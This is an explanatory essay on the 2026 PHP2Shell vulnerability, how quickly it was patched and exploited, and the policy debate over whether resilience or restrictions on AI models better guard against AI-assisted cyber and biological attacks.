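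The leak left administrators almost no time to prepare. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised them to consider disconnecting any system they could not repair immediately, and the Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took websites offline. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed.

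The first confirmed successful PHP2Shell attack hit decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to attract attackers, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported still no sign of mass exploitation by 26 October.

About three weeks after the repair, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. In the most serious case, an attacker got into a network affiliated with the US government and tried to take over user accounts there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* reports that Palo Alto's researchers attributed the activity to a Chinese-speaking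 attacker. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that the security firm Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

The true number may be higher. One form of the attack can leave little evidence because it reads passwords from a server's memory without running a program on the server. Thieves often wait weeks before using stolen passwords, so the victim may not connect their use to the attack.

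The repair was probably not the main reason for the lack of mass attacks. Nearly a month after its release, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to figures from the security firm Censys cited by Cybernews. The experts who spoke to ITPro pointed to the difficulty of the attack, which depends on details of each server that an outsider cannot easily discover. Cloudflare also gave its customers free filters against known versions of the attack. If the flaw had been easy to exploit, defenders working at the same speed might have failed badly.

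Repairs were slow mainly where individual owners had to act. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that did not yet have the repair on 22 October. Where a hosting company updated PHP for its customers, 96% of sites had the repair within two days of its release. On cloud servers whose owners installed their own updates, 13% did, and 23% had it after two weeks. IPinfo may have missed some repairs that did not change the version number, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Automatic updates would probably protect more small organisations than giving each of them a better AI for finding flaws.

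### Who gains more from AI

The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Software makers have some advantages as defenders. They can search their own code before they sell it, and once they have written a repair, they can copy it to every user at almost no cost. But attackers do not have to worry about breaking a customer's website, or wait for volunteers to agree on the best solution.

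In May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University drew an encouraging comparison with automated tools that find software flaws, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. These tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers could bring down major websites.

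The period of change is dangerous because defenders have to repair nearly every flaw before they are much safer. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the developers first repair 90 of the flaws, the chance is still 40%, and it falls to 5% only when a single flaw is left. If a better AI raises the attacker's chance per flaw to 20% while ten flaws remain, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89%. AI that can examine a whole program at once makes repairing nearly everything more realistic than it used to be, but it doesn't help if the repairs are delayed.

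Defenders can also avoid depending on any single program. An intruder usually has to pass several obstacles to reach anything valuable. If there are five, and each has an independent 50% chance of stopping the intruder, the intruder gets past all five only about 3% of the time. Real obstacles are less independent. In the network affiliated with the US government, the attacker took over a firewall and found a stored password there that helped with the next step.

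### Why biology is harder to repair

A hospital can disconnect an infected server and restore it from a backup, but it can't restore a patient this way, and people can't download immunity to a new virus as computers download security patches.

The timing is also worse for vaccines than for software repairs. PHP's developers had 71 days between Calif's report and the release of the repair, and for most of that time few attackers, if any, knew about the flaw. Work on a vaccine would probably begin only after a new virus had started to spread. Suppose 100 people have caught it when doctors recognise it, and this number doubles every week. A vaccine that took 20 weeks would arrive after about 100 million infections, and one that took 10 weeks after about 100,000. A real epidemic would slow down as people became immune or avoided each other, so the first figure is probably too high, but each week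 of delay would still allow many more infections.

Preparation can also slow the spread. In the same example, if better ventilation and a ready supply of good masks made infections double every two weeks instead of every week, only about 100,000 people would have caught the virus after 20 weeks. This would help as much as developing the vaccine twice as fast, and the same measures would work against many airborne viruses.

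Defenders against biological attacks have one advantage, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Unlike an AI company's monitoring, these measures could catch someone who ran a downloaded model at home or used no AI at all.

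Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it well. If a buyer tries to place a dangerous order with 100 suppliers, each of which independently catches 99% of such orders, there is a 63% chance that at least one will miss it. Suppliers could reduce this risk by telling each other about the orders they refuse, but a supplier that did not screen at all would undo most of the benefit. A government would probably have to make screening compulsory.

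### Making resilience central

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposed building resilience alongside limits on what AI systems can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give it a larger role in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they published on 10 November to announce a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

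They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society can't rely only on aligning models or stopping them from spreading. They want many kinds of defence, and write that resilience, the most neglected of these, "must become central".

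In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer this approach to coercion. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Licensing AI models can do all three. They also expect such controls to grow. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, and might then have to approve every release and limit where researchers could travel. A discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences.

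They accept that limiting access can help for a short time, and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, as well as rewards for experts who find flaws in their systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for the same priority, arguing that if accidents and misuse become permanent, a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how much is left after it pays for the damage they cause.

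Resilience is only a partial alternative to coercion. Compulsory DNA screening restricts harmless laboratories because of harm that somebody else might do, so it has two of the three features that Kapoor and Narayanan count against extraordinary measures. It is easier to justify than a ban on AI models mainly because it burdens honest people so little. Public funding for hospital security also depends on compulsory taxes. The main form of coercion that resilience avoids is government control over who may build or publish an AI.

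It also requires a government that can pass laws, fund many small projects and coordinate its own agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this, which they think is one reason officials are tempted to issue orders to AI companies instead. They argue that the government must improve anyway, because AI will not be the last dangerous technology. That is true, but it does not help much if a dangerous model appears before the government improves.

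Critics' more fundamental objection is that one successful attack may be enough, so defences have to work everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Even if most of the world were well prepared, those actors could look for places that were not.

This objection is more serious the further the damage from one successful attack can spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 99% chance of withstanding a cyberattack. About ten will fail, which could be terrible for their patients, but the other 990 will keep working. Raising each hospital's chance to 99.5% would save about five more. If a single failure anywhere could start a pandemic, ten failures might be hardly worse than one, and the same improvement would achieve almost nothing. Software can be closer to the pandemic case when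 most organisations depend on the same program, as they do with PHP. An easily exploited flaw in PHP could have made thousands of them fail in the same week.

However, restrictions on AI must also succeed everywhere, since a single theft or open release can defeat them for good. A failure at one hospital, by contrast, leaves the other hospitals' defences intact. Restrictions and resilience lower different factors in the earlier risk formula. Neither has to be perfect to be worth having, and each is more valuable if the other might fail.

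For hacking, the record since 2025 supports relying mostly on monitoring, temporary limits on access, and faster repair. Attackers broke into some important networks without causing anything close to a catastrophe, and the worst delays were in repairs that money and automatic updates could speed up. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, and waiting for one would be reckless. If a model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, resilience would not be a good reason to publish its weights until reliable screening, rapid vaccines and protection against airborne infection were in place, which they are not yet.
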